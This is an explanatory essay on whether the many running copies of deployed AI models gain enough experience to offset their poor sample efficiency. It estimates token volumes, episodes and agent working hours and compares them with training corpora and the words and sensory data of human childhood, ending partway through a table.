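# How Much Experience Deployed AI Models Generate, Compared with Human Lifetimes of Learning

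## The argument that many copies can make up for slow learning

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from text and other data before their developers release them. After release, many copies of the same model run at once, answering questions, writing software and doing office work. Together they do more of this work in a day than one person could in a lifetime. All the running copies of one model, or of one developer's models, make up a fleet. People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether a fleet gains experience from its work as a human worker does, by getting better at the job.

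The disagreement matters because models are slow learners. They have much lower sample efficiency than people, meaning that they need far more data to reach the same level of skill. The ratio between the two amounts of data is the sample-efficiency gap. *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, estimates that a leading model takes in close to a million times as much language as a person does on the way to adulthood. One common reply is that the gap is tolerable because a developer pays for the learning once and every copy shares the result. This is called the amortization argument, after the accounting term for spreading a large cost over many years or uses.

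### How a model learns, and when it stops

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training changes. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text and other data, called the pretraining corpus. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts every weight slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Meta pretrained Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens.

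Reinforcement learning usually follows. The developer gives the model tasks. One task from start to finish is an episode, and the record of the model's actions and their results is a trajectory. A checking program or a grader scores the outcome, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in an interview with Patel published in November 2025 that the weakness of the simplest form is that the model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before it submits a solution, and it learns nothing until that solution is scored.

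Patel thinks of reinforcement learning as a way to manufacture data. The developer uses computing power to generate attempts until some pass the check, then trains the model on those. This works only if the model already has some chance of success, so developers also buy worked examples from human experts in many fields. A model trained this way makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

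In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The model learns from the text of the current session and uses what it learned until the session ends. Patel's example, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), is writing an essay with a model. The model's suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, and he rewrites them. It then starts to make good suggestions, but what it learned about his style is lost when the session ends. Mowshowitz thinks that giving the model well-chosen examples at the start of each session would solve much of this particular problem.

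In-context learning is quick but takes up a lot of storage. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) gives a rough calculation for Llama 3 70B. The model's working memory of a session grows by 320 kilobytes with every token, while its weights take up 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. This compares storage space, not knowledge, but it suggests why a model can't keep open every session it has ever had.

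A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a copy that fails at a task will tend to fail at it again unless someone puts a warning in its context. Most released models lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from what they encounter after release. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at the CoLLAS conference, describes this as a gap that researchers often point to, and adds that many current evaluation and alignment methods assume a single base model that never changes.

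One exception is Cursor Tab, a feature that learns from use to predict a programmer's next edit. Patel reports that it trains on more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits the programmer will accept. A developer can also train its next model on records of the current model's sessions, though this is slower. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Patel and Sutskever, who both treat the general problem of learning from use as a serious obstacle, with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem is easier than it looks.

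### Spreading the cost

The amortization argument has two versions, which are easily confused. In his essay on learning on the job, Patel attributes the cost version to optimists about current training methods. They can grant, he writes, that a model in training is a million times less sample-efficient than a person, because the developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. On this view, the model's capability within a session and how quickly it learns there are what matter to the customer.

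A developer can spread the cost of training a model over all the sessions it serves. If a training run costs $1 billion and the model serves 10 billion sessions before it is replaced, training adds ten cents to the cost of each session. A training method that cost twice as much would add another ten cents. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a programmer with a learning disability who has to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming competent. This person would reach retirement age with most of the reading still to do, and even someone who finished could work on only one project at a time. Patel concludes that with models, a company can be "ludicrously inefficient in training them and still be wildly in the green."

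He takes the revenues of the AI companies as a sign that this works for common tasks. It works much less well for uncommon ones, as a story in Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) illustrates. At a dinner, a biologist said she had lately been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel objects that the training would have to suit the way this one laboratory prepares its slides, and that someone would have to start again for the next small task in the next laboratory. If the custom training cost $50,000 and there were 5,000 slides to read, the cost would be ten dollars a slide, with no other customer to share it.

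### Pooling the experience

In the experience version of the argument, the data come from thousands of copies doing different jobs. The developer collects these data and trains one model on all of them, so every copy then has the lessons of every other copy.

The cost version of the argument can hold even if this one fails. A developer that deleted every session when it ended would still spread its training costs over billions of sessions, but it would have no record of them for a model to learn from. Patel thinks the industry is not far from this position. By his figures, a leading developer uses between 30 and 50 per cent of its computing power to serve users, and he complains that this work currently does nothing productive to improve the model.

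The two versions also lead to different forecasts. If only the cost version is true, models get good at tasks that somebody prepared training for in advance. If the experience version is true as well, they also get better at whatever customers ask of them, including work that nobody built a training set for.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives the best-known account of how copies can share what they learn. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that each copy sees different data and computes how to change its own weights to absorb them. The copies then exchange these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average. With a trillion connections, they exchange something like a trillion bits. People can't share learning this way, so a student has to imitate what a teacher says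 and does, which Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calls "a slow and painful process".

Hinton says this sharing is why chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He is describing training, in which many copies in a data centre each read a different slice of the corpus and average their changes after every small step, so they never drift far apart. The copies that customers use don't do this. Pooling is therefore already routine when the developer has prepared the data and every prediction has a clear target, but Hinton's claim doesn't establish whether it would also work on the untidy records of real jobs.

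Several people who discuss merging the experience of many copies, including Sutskever, have in mind a better learner than today's models. Sutskever told Patel that he pictures a superintelligence as something like a very bright fifteen-year-old who knows little and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor, so its deployment would itself include a period of trial and error. Patel then suggested that if instances of one model learned every job in the economy at once and combined what they had learned, the result would be superintelligent in practice, even without further software improvements. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely but that its speed was hard to predict. He did not address the claim about merging.

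Patel had made the same suggestion in June 2025, also on the condition that somebody first solves continual learning at something like the human level. In the December essay he passes on an idea from a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Agents, which could be specialists, would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model. That model would absorb the lessons in batches by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of others. Millidge wasn't predicting that this would come soon. In a passage that Patel quotes, Millidge takes the billions of dollars that companies spend on expert examples as a sign that current systems still lack the core of learning, and he lengthens his forecast slightly as a result.

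In all these accounts, having many copies multiplies the abilities of a good learner. A bolder claim is that many copies can make up for poor learning. A reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* puts this most plainly. Judging by how the reply discusses the forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, its writer is probably Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario. He asks Patel to consider the whole collective of copies rather than the individual agent. He argues that the collective might still need 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at something, but that with tens of thousands of copies collecting data, and the collection managed intelligently, it would learn new skills and jobs faster than people do.

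His proposed mechanism is only partly learning from use. The collective would study its trajectories and talk to customers to find a skill it was weak at, then put the equivalent of thousands of engineers to work building practice environments for that skill. The developer would learn from deployment what to train for and get some of the data from it, but much of the practice would still happen in the data centre.

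*AI 2027* describes a more direct form of pooling. As Kokotajlo summarized it in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, the developer adds a further round of training every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of real on-the-job data. The exchange also covers when AI might be able to learn on the job as well as a person. In June 2025 Patel put even odds on this happening by 2032, and Kokotajlo put even odds on the end of 2028. Kokotajlo gave the earlier date because he expected automated programming to speed up AI research, so he wasn't relying on the fleet's experience alone.

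By 2026 Patel himself was suggesting that the experience version might arrive at the end of 2027. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes an agent that works alongside a customer for a week. If the customer gives it a thumbs up, the developer distils what the agent learned into the base model. One candidate method is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole week in its context. By then, models would improve mainly through experience from deployment.

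Patel also raises the main doubt about this argument. He points out that changing weights takes far more data than learning in context, and that the online learners companies have shipped so far all had to learn the same thing across millions of users. A session that gives a person plenty to learn from may still contain too little data to train a better model.

### What has to be true

Put as an argument, the experience version needs six premises, which the following sections test in turn.

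1. The volume is large. The fleet has to meet enough fresh material to outweigh the sample-efficiency gap, and text that a copy reads for the tenth time shouldn't count ten times.

2. The developer can use the records. Much of a fleet's work belongs to customers, and according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) the pitch that wins business customers today is a promise never to train on their data.

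3. The records carry feedback. Something in the episode, or after it, has to show whether the model did well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose comments Mowshowitz also reproduces, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He considers current models worse than people at judging their own work reliably, though he sees this as a difference of degree.

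4. The records are varied enough. A million copies that do the same thing in the same way add little to what the first thousand found out, and Patel expects returns to fall for this reason.

5. The skill offers enough trials. Code offers millions. Wars don't, as the reply to Patel concedes.

6. Training can absorb the lessons. The developer needs a method that turns records into changes of the weights, helps on new cases and leaves older skills intact. Training a model to predict the full transcript of its working week would be a poor choice, Patel argues, since nobody gets better at a job by memorizing every day of it.

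A rough formula shows how the premises combine. Let N be the number of copies at work on one skill, and r the number of tasks each copy meets for every task that a person in the same job meets. Let q be the share of those tasks that ends up teaching the model something, after the losses from unusable records, missing feedback and repetition. Let g be the sample-efficiency gap for that skill. By the calendar, then,

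learning speed of the fleet relative to one person = N × r × q ÷ g

The reply to Patel assumes that g is 1,000 and that N is in the tens of thousands. The example here further assumes that N is 20,000 and r is 1. If every task counted, the fleet would learn 20 times as fast as a person, and would take about five weeks to master a job that takes a person two years. If one task in 20 counted, the fleet would also take two years. If one in 100 counted, it would take ten years.

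The result depends just as heavily on the gap, g. If g is a million, the same 20,000 copies learn 50 times more slowly than one person, even if none of their experience is wasted. Matching that person would take a million copies in the same job. N includes only the copies doing that job, which for most jobs will be a small part of the fleet.

The formula also applies to recordings of people. Forethought imagines 1,000 workers in one occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would give an AI about 300 years of experience. If a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn the same thing, and every recorded hour is useful, those 300 years would teach it roughly what one newcomer learns in the same four months. Forethought expects AI systems to take over AI research first and find a learning algorithm about as sample-efficient as a person,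 so its forecast doesn't depend on making up for slow learning with more data. With such an algorithm, 300 years of recordings would be ample.

The formula simplifies in the fleet's favor by treating 20,000 tasks done at the same time as equal to 20,000 done one after another. A person who makes a mistake on Monday can avoid it on Tuesday and discover the next difficulty, but copies that share the same weights can all keep making that mistake until the next update. Weekly or daily training, as in *AI 2027*, would shorten the wait, but a fleet would still need many rounds of training to learn a skill that people build through a thousand successive corrections.

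## Counting the tokens, tasks and working hours of deployed models

The argument's first premise is that a fleet encounters a very large volume of material. AI companies usually report volume in processed tokens, which include every token a model reads or writes, counted again each time the model rereads the same text. This measure is useful for billing and planning data centres, because rereading takes computing power too. But it greatly overstates experience, much as counting a lawyer's fifty readings of one contract as fifty contracts would.

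### What the published totals include

*I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the text of a conference speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reports that Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). The figure had been roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. Pichai describes the scope only as "across our surfaces". The products he lists include the AI summaries in Google's search engine, which had over 2.5 billion monthly users, and the Gemini chatbot app, which had more than 900 million.

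Pichai also presents the total as a sign of what outside developers are building, so it presumably includes Google's application programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to call its models. The API handled about 19 billion tokens a minute in May, or 0.8 quadrillion a month, a quarter of the total. Google's own staff used another three trillion tokens a day through internal programming tools, or about 3 per cent of the total. If both are part of the total, around 70 per cent came from search, the chatbot and other products. Some of the tokens may not be text, since Pichai defines them as "the fundamental units of data our models process".

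Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the API's traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute on October 28, 40 per cent more than three months before and more than four times the level of a year before. If all of Google's traffic had grown as fast as the API since May, the company would now process about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month, but search summaries and business software may have grown at a different pace.

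The largest published total is for China, whose models processed more than 500 trillion tokens a day as of June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026), which credits the Chinese outlet IT Home. This total covers all models and companies in the country and comes to about 15 quadrillion tokens a month, nearly five times Google's figure for May. TechNode attributes part of the growth to agents, which repeatedly retrieve information, read their context and call tools.

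OpenRouter, a company that passes its customers' requests on to models from dozens of developers, publishes the most detailed breakdown. *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the company's weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. OpenRouter handled 3.13 quadrillion tokens over those twelve months, nearly half of them in the last eight full weeks.

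| Traffic | Date | Reported volume | Tokens in 30 days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products (Pichai) | May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion a month | 3.2 quadrillion | One developer, many models and products |
| Google's API (Rijo) | October 2026 | nearly 32 billion a minute | 1.4 quadrillion | Customers' software; presumably part of the Google total |
| China (TechNode) | June 2026 | over 500 trillion a day | 15 quadrillion | All developers in the country |
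| OpenRouter | late November 2026 | 250 trillion a week | 1.1 quadrillion | Models from dozens of developers |

The reported volumes are measured, and the monthly equivalents are calculated from them. Adding the rows would count many tokens twice. A request that reaches a Gemini model through OpenRouter is in OpenRouter's count and most likely in Google's, and a request to a Chinese model may be in both OpenRouter's count and China's. Volumes from different dates are also hard to compare, because one platform's traffic can grow 46-fold in a year.

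Token totals for a country or a platform combine the traffic of many developers' models, so they are larger than the total for any one model. On OpenRouter, for example, the most used model in the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast, handled 652 billion tokens, or 12 per cent of the platform's traffic.

### How rereading inflates the count

A model keeps no record of a conversation between requests, so the software that runs an agent normally sends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a bug. The first request contains the instruction, and the model replies with a command to open a file. The second request contains the instruction, the reply and the file. The third contains all of that, plus the model's first attempted fix and the resulting error message. By the tenth request, the token count includes the instruction ten times and the file nine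 times.

OpenRouter scores each API key, the credential that identifies a customer's software, on seven signals, such as how often the key calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. It classes high-scoring keys as agentic, low-scoring keys as human and those in between as mixed. These labels are based on behaviour and don't establish who or what is using a key. In October 2026, agentic keys averaged 112 turns per conversation and 86,200 tokens per request. Input, the text that goes into the model, made up 99 per cent of their tokens.

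If each turn is one request, the average agent conversation processes 112 × 86,200 tokens, or about 9.7 million. The number of new tokens, counted once when they first appear, depends on how the conversation grows. The simplest assumption is that it starts from nothing and grows by the same amount with every request. The average length of 86,200 tokens is then half the final length, so the whole conversation contains about 172,000 new tokens, or roughly 130,000 words. The number of processed tokens is about 56 times the number of new ones.

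The general rule for a conversation of n requests that grows evenly is

processed tokens ÷ new tokens = (n + 1) ÷ 2

which for 112 requests gives 56.5, or 56 with the rounder n ÷ 2. The amount of text that each request adds doesn't affect the ratio. Only the number of requests does, so as agents work for longer without a break, the published totals will grow faster than the new material in them.

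Much of that new material is the model's own writing. If output is 1 per cent of the tokens, the model writes about 860 tokens per request and 97,000 per conversation, more than half of the 172,000 new tokens. The other 75,000 or so are instructions, files and tool results from outside. Because the 99 per cent figure is rounded, the model's true share of the new material could be anywhere from 28 to 84 per cent.

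The factor of 56 is an estimate, and common features of agents could halve or double it. Many agents start with a long set of standing instructions and tool descriptions. If a conversation opens at 30,000 tokens and grows evenly to 142,400, the average request is the same size as before, but the factor rises to 68. If those opening 30,000 tokens are identical in every conversation, they count as new only once across the whole fleet, and the factor rises to 86.

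Summaries lower the ratio of processed to new tokens. When a conversation gets too long, agent software often replaces it with a short summary. An agent that did this once, halfway through, would fill its context to 172,000 tokens twice. It would encounter about 345,000 new tokens while processing the same 9.7 million, a ratio of 28. With three evenly spaced summaries, the ratio would be 14.

The ratio also depends on how much conversations vary in length. Suppose that half of all agent conversations have 24 turns and the other half have 200. The mean is still 112, but the long conversations account for most of the rereading, which raises the ratio for the whole set to about 91. If the agent's message and the response to it count as two turns, however, 112 turns make only 56 requests and the ratio falls to 28.

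Prices provide some independent evidence of this rereading. Companies that run models store the results of processing a text so they can reuse them when the same text is sent again, and they charge less for the stored tokens. On OpenRouter, a fresh input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a stored one, and an output token costs 28 times as much as a stored one. In the week of November 9, the average price per million tokens was 12 cents on agentic keys and 41 cents on human keys. At the agentic price, the average agent conversation of 9.7 million tokens costs about $1.16. The low price can't be used to measure the amount of repetition, because customers have also moved to cheaper models. In early January, tokens cost slightly more on agentic keys than on human ones.

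### Chats compared with agents

The factor of 56 applies only to agents. Human keys on OpenRouter averaged 6 turns per conversation and about 3,500 tokens per request, which gives a factor of 3.5. Agentic keys accounted for 79 per cent of all tokens in November, and in the last full week of the month they used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys.

| OpenRouter | Agentic keys | Human keys | Status |
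|---|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 112 | 6 | measured, October |
| Tokens per request | 86,200 | about 3,500 | measured, October |
| Processed tokens per conversation | 9.7 million | 21,000 | estimated |
| New tokens per conversation | 172,000 | 6,000 | estimated |
| Processed tokens in the week | 198 trillion | 24 trillion | estimated |
| Conversations in the week | 20 million | 1.1 billion | estimated |
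| New tokens in the week | 3.5 trillion | 6.8 trillion | estimated |

On these estimates, the human keys brought in about twice as much new text as the agents. This result is fragile because many chat applications send the same long instructions with every request. If 2,000 of the 3,500 tokens were such instructions, the human keys' new text would drop to 2.9 trillion tokens, less than the agents'. Still, counting processed tokens gives a badly distorted picture of where new material comes from, since agents lead on that count by 8 to 1.

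The amount of new text Google's models process depends on the same mix. Of the 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, about 57 trillion would be new if all of them came from agents like OpenRouter's, and about 900 trillion if all of them came from short chats. Both estimates rest on an assumed mix, and search doesn't fit either pattern well. A model that summarizes search results mostly processes existing web pages, and it may process a popular page many thousands of times.

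### Counting episodes

Token counts measure the length of the record. For a learner that improves by trying things and seeing the results, the number of episodes matters at least as much. Episodes are harder to count because companies log requests rather than tasks.

OpenRouter handled 209 billion requests in the twelve months to November 2026, with an average of about 15,000 tokens each. For an agent, a request is a single step, such as opening a file. A conversation is closer to a whole task, and by the estimate above, agents had about 20 million conversations in a week. OpenRouter's figure for agents' share of requests, 21 per cent in November, provides a check on that estimate. Twenty million conversations of 112 turns make 2.3 billion agentic requests, and the human keys' traffic works out at 6.8 billion, so agents would make about a quarter of the requests, or somewhat less once the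 mixed keys are included.

The number of transcripts can differ from the number of tasks. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, collected 5,305 transcripts of sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in January 2026. They averaged about 758 transcripts per person, or 24 per person per day. Some users dropped one request for another mid-session, so one transcript covered several tasks. Some opened a new session to retry what had failed in the last one, so one task spanned several transcripts. Agents can also divide a task among subagents, further copies that work on parts of it in parallel, which can add more transcripts for the same task.

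Chatbots produce many more episodes, most of them short. Pichai doesn't say how many requests the Gemini app receives each day, but he says that daily requests grew more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while the number of users a little more than doubled. The average user was therefore sending about three times as many requests. Rijo reports that the app had passed a billion monthly users by October. Even one request per user per month would produce more than a billion episodes a month, though many would be a single question with no follow-up.

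Agents are also spreading to new kinds of work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* measures this among the company's own staff by output tokens, which a model writes only once, so rereading the same text doesn't inflate the count. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median user's output grew more than 50-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. The average lawyer or recruiter there now generates over 85 per cent of their output tokens with Codex, OpenAI's agent, which began as a tool for programmers. But these are employees of an AI company, who had strong reasons to adopt agents early.

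### Agents' hours on the clock

People usually measure human experience in time, such as two years spent learning a job or twenty years practicing surgery. An agent's hours can mean the time it spends running, the time a person would have needed for the same work, or that human time reduced to account for failed work. These measures can differ several times over.

OpenRouter's figures allow a rough estimate of running time. The median gap between requests from an agentic key was 8.5 seconds, so a conversation of 112 requests lasts about 16 minutes. At that rate, the 2.3 billion agentic requests in the last full week of November took about 5.4 million hours, equivalent to 32,000 agents running continuously throughout the week. The estimate is probably low, because a few long pauses raise the average gap without changing the median, and a key that runs several agents at once sends requests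 more often than any one of them does.

OpenAI has published the running time of agents in its own research organization. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August 2026 agents ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human shift, as Jungco (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. This doesn't mean that agents did the work of three more researchers. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, or about 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes a second OpenAI report from November. For more than two thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at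 least four agents at once.

Spending on agents has risen faster than their running time. At the prices outside customers pay, OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 by October. This fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which uses the same kind of valuation. Over those two months or so, the median value roughly quadrupled, while the average running time didn't quite double. An hour of agent work therefore seems to use more tokens than before, or more expensive ones, but the agent doesn't necessarily handle more tasks in that hour.

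### Converting to a person's hours

METR tried to convert the agents' work in its 5,305 transcripts into human time. A language model shortened each transcript but kept the changes to the code. A second model, GPT-5, then estimated how long an experienced software engineer with full knowledge of the project would have needed to produce the same results without AI. METR measured the time its staff actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which a person typed at least one message. It counted each window once, even if the person was directing several agents. The time savings factor is the estimated time without AI divided by the time the staff spent, and it ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people.

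When METR checked GPT-5's estimates against 34 human ones, GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, and more often too long than too short. METR also asked several of its staff how much faster they had worked, and all gave lower numbers than the study's central estimates. It therefore regards the study's time-savings factor as a soft upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. One reason the factor may be too high is that people also used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped. Such work made up about 47 per cent of the estimated time in the eight code contributions that one staff member had labelled.

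Work that people would have skipped without an agent still counts as experience, although it complicates a study of productivity. An agent faces the same programming problems whether or not the tool it builds is necessary. A more important limitation here is that people mostly give agents tasks they expect them to manage. The transcripts therefore contain few examples of work that agents can't yet do, which is the work they would learn most from.

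The factor describes an hour of a person's time, during which several agents may be running. The staff member with the highest factor, about 13, averaged at least 2.74 agents at once, including subagents, which comes to about 4.7 hours of an engineer's work per agent-hour (one agent running for one hour). The other six averaged between 1.07 and 1.57 agents, so the lowest factor, 1.5, implies between 1 and 1.4 hours. Agents may also have kept running while nobody was typing, which would lower these figures. A reasonable estimate for programming is that an agent-hour covers one to five hours of a person's work, with the upper end less likely.

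This range already accounts for failed work because METR instructed GPT-5 to give no credit for work that the user rejected or abandoned. Multiplying the range by a success rate would subtract those failures twice.

OpenAI's figures, reported by The Rundown AI, give agents' success rates by task length. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Given a hundred three-hour tasks, or 300 hours of a researcher's work, agents would finish 138 hours' worth at October's rate and 69 at March's. Given a hundred six-hour tasks, or 600 hours of work, they would finish 210 hours' worth at October's rate and 78 at March's.

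Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better models may not account for all of this improvement. With human help, agents finish more work than the unaided rates suggest. In OpenAI's September data, which cover the first seven months of 2026, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An automated classifier produced those success rates, which exclude tasks with unclear outcomes.

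Anthropic uses another measure based on human time. It estimates the share of its AI research and development in which its model Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised, with tasks weighted by the hours people would need to do them. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August 2026. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings used in the estimate.

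Weighting tasks by success makes sense for measuring how much work got done. The unweighted number of tasks is a better starting point for estimating how much a fleet could learn, because a failed attempt is also an episode and is sometimes more instructive than a successful one.

### How much learning this volume could support

These figures can replace some of the assumptions in the earlier formula, in which the fleet's learning speed relative to one person is N × r × q ÷ g. N × r is the number of full-time workers who would meet as many tasks as the fleet does. OpenRouter's agents ran for an estimated 5.4 million hours in one week. If each hour covered between one and five hours of a person's work, the agents met as many tasks as 135,000 to 680,000 people working 40 hours a week. The upper end is generous, since METR's staff were using Claude Code for programming, while 78 per cent of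 OpenRouter's tokens that week went to open-weight models.

That total covers every model on the platform and every kind of work. Suppose one model accounts for 12 per cent of the total, as the leading model did a year earlier, and a tenth of that model's work exercises one skill. N × r is then between about 1,600 and 8,100. With a sample-efficiency gap of 1,000, the number in the reply to Patel, the fleet would learn that skill 1.6 to 8 times as fast as one person if every task taught it something. If only one task in 20 taught it something, the fleet would learn the skill 2.5 to 12 times more slowly than a person.

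OpenRouter carries only part of a large developer's traffic. Google's API alone processed about 30 per cent more tokens a minute in October than all of OpenRouter did in late November. Google's internal programming tools may be a more useful source of experience for it, since the work is its own. Pichai said these tools processed more than three trillion tokens a day in May, up from half a trillion in March. If each conversation with them used as many tokens as the average agent conversation on OpenRouter, Google's staff were starting about 310,000 conversations a day. Pichai says this use created "a powerful feedback loop" that helped to improve Gemini 3.5.

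### Capacity for more agents

The number of chips limits how much work deployed models can do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The estimate combines chip sales data with an index of how well chips perform when running models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that such an index is useful because newer chips can improve on older ones by much more than their raw speed suggests.

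The 4.6-fold growth helps put the token figures in proportion. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew 46-fold over roughly the past year, and OpenAI's researchers recently doubled their use of agents every month, a pace that would multiply it about 4,000 times in a year. The world's hardware can't have supported growth like that everywhere. Some of it must come from customers switching platforms, from smaller models that need less computing per token, and from stored text that takes little computing to reread. The amount of work agents do has probably grown much more slowly than the fastest token counts.

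Capacity is still expected to grow a great deal. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI chips manufacturers could build from the expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that currently limits production. They conclude that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models. Those agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do now. The number of agents could be much higher with cheap models, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion.

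A hundred million agents would be about 3,000 times as many as the 32,000 that OpenRouter's traffic implies. Spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of job, that would be 100,000 copies in each, five times the number in the earlier example. But an even spread is unlikely when so much of the demand is for programming, and the copies would be split among several developers. Li and Bye also warn that slow construction of data centres could delay the hardware. Their estimate is of how many agents the chips could run, but a fleet gains experience only from the tasks customers give it.

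## The volume set against training corpora and human lifetimes

Whether a fleet's experience is large depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparisons are the text a model reads in training and what a person takes in while growing up or learning a job. Training text is measured in tokens. For a person, researchers count the words heard and read, the data that reach the senses, or the hours spent working, and the choice of measure can change which total is larger. A child encounters far fewer words than a model does, but by some estimates takes in more data overall.

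### Words heard and read

The best evidence concerns small children, who can wear a recorder all day. *Growing Up in a Digital World* counted the adult words spoken around 84 two-year-olds and found an average of 17,267 a day, ranging from about 4,200 to 34,400. At the average rate, a child would hear 6.3 million words a year and 76 million by age 12. The total by that age would be 19 million in the quietest home and 151 million in the most talkative.

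The often repeated figure of 100 million words by age 12 comes from a competition to train language models on no more text than a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) starts from an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and rounds up to 100 million. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the psychologist Michael Frank gives a higher approximate upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three.

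The number of words an adult has encountered depends on how they spend their days. Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *How Many Words Do We Know?*, start from recordings in which students spoke about 16,000 words a day. If people hear as many words as they speak, they hear 117 million by age 20, or 234 million counting their own speech. By the same age, someone who watched the television channel BBC1 all day would reach 545 million, and someone who read quickly for 16 hours a day from birth would reach 2.1 billion.

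Patel's 200 million tokens by adulthood is well within this range. He assumes 2,000 words an hour, which over 16 waking hours a day gives 210 million words by age 18, so he is treating a word as a token. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) also treats a word as a token, and its 30,000 words a day is close to Patel's 32,000. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a range of 30 to 400 million words by age 20. Converted to tokens, that range would make Patel's figure up to five times too high or nearly three times too low.

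Errors of that size hardly change the comparison with models. The imaginary person who reads all day takes in about 2.8 billion tokens by age 20, and a pretraining corpus of 30 trillion tokens is still more than 10,000 times larger.

### Sensory data

Counting words leaves out most of the information that reaches a child. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human senses gather about a billion bits of data a second, most of it from the eyes. A cone, one of the eye's light-sensitive cells, can transmit about 270 bits a second, and each eye has about 6 million cones.

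The retina compresses this signal before it leaves the eye. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and Zheng and Meister calculate that they carry at most 100 million bits a second. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pigs that, scaled up to a human retina, give about 10 million bits a second. *The restless brain* gives 1 million, of which only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes.

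People act on much less than that, about 10 bits a second according to Zheng and Meister's review of typing, memory contests, video games and other tasks. An expert typist, for example, types ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit of information because the text is so predictable.

The table applies these rates to a child's first 12 years, about 200 million waking seconds. It compares the totals with a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which holds roughly 160 trillion bits at four bits a token. Both conversions come from a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong that disputes most of the sample-efficiency gap. All the totals are estimates.

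| Where the data are measured | Bits per second | Total by age 12, in bits | Compared with the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the senses (Zheng and Meister) | 1 billion | 200 quadrillion | 1,250 times as much |
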